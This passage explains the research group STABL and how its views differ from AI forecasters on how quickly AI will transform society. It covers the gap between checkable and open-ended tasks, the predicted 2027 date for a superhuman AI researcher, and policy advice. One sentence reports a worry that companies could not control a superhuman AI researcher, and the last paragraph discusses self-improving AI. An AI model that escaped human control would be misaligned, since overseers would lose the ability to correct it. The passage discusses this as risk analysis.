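On the same day that the AI Futures Project brought its forecast forward, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a nonprofit research organization, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expected AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and called advanced AI a transformative technology. But they thought the speed at which people and organizations change would determine how quickly AI changed society.

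Kapoor and colleagues sorted opinion by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its use seriously. Many AI executives, and surprisingly some of the industry's harshest critics, take only the potential seriously and assume that superintelligence would overcome the obstacles. Others take the obstacles seriously but treat existing institutions as fixed and try to fit AI around them. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to study how institutions could change. For example, if AI finds new drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years, they would ask whether trials could become faster and remain safe.

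They disagreed with the forecasters about the evidence on automated research. They saw a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks a program can check and its performance on open-ended ones. Time horizons and test-score indexes mostly measure checkable tasks, and so does METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled. If AI improves much more slowly at open-ended research, then the 2027 date for a superhuman researcher, which comes from extending those trends, is too early. If AI companies can turn enough research into checkable tasks, the chasm will matter less. STABL plans to repeat its open-ended tests on new models to find out.

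Their advice also differs. Lifland and colleagues wanted an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they thought companies were not on track to control a superhuman AI researcher. Kapoor and colleagues expected highly capable models to remain widely available whatever governments did, so they put more weight on making society resilient to misuse and failure. Yet their first research question is how to measure progress toward AI that improves itself. Researchers who doubt that an intelligence explosion is near are now studying it too, partly to have warning if they are wrong.
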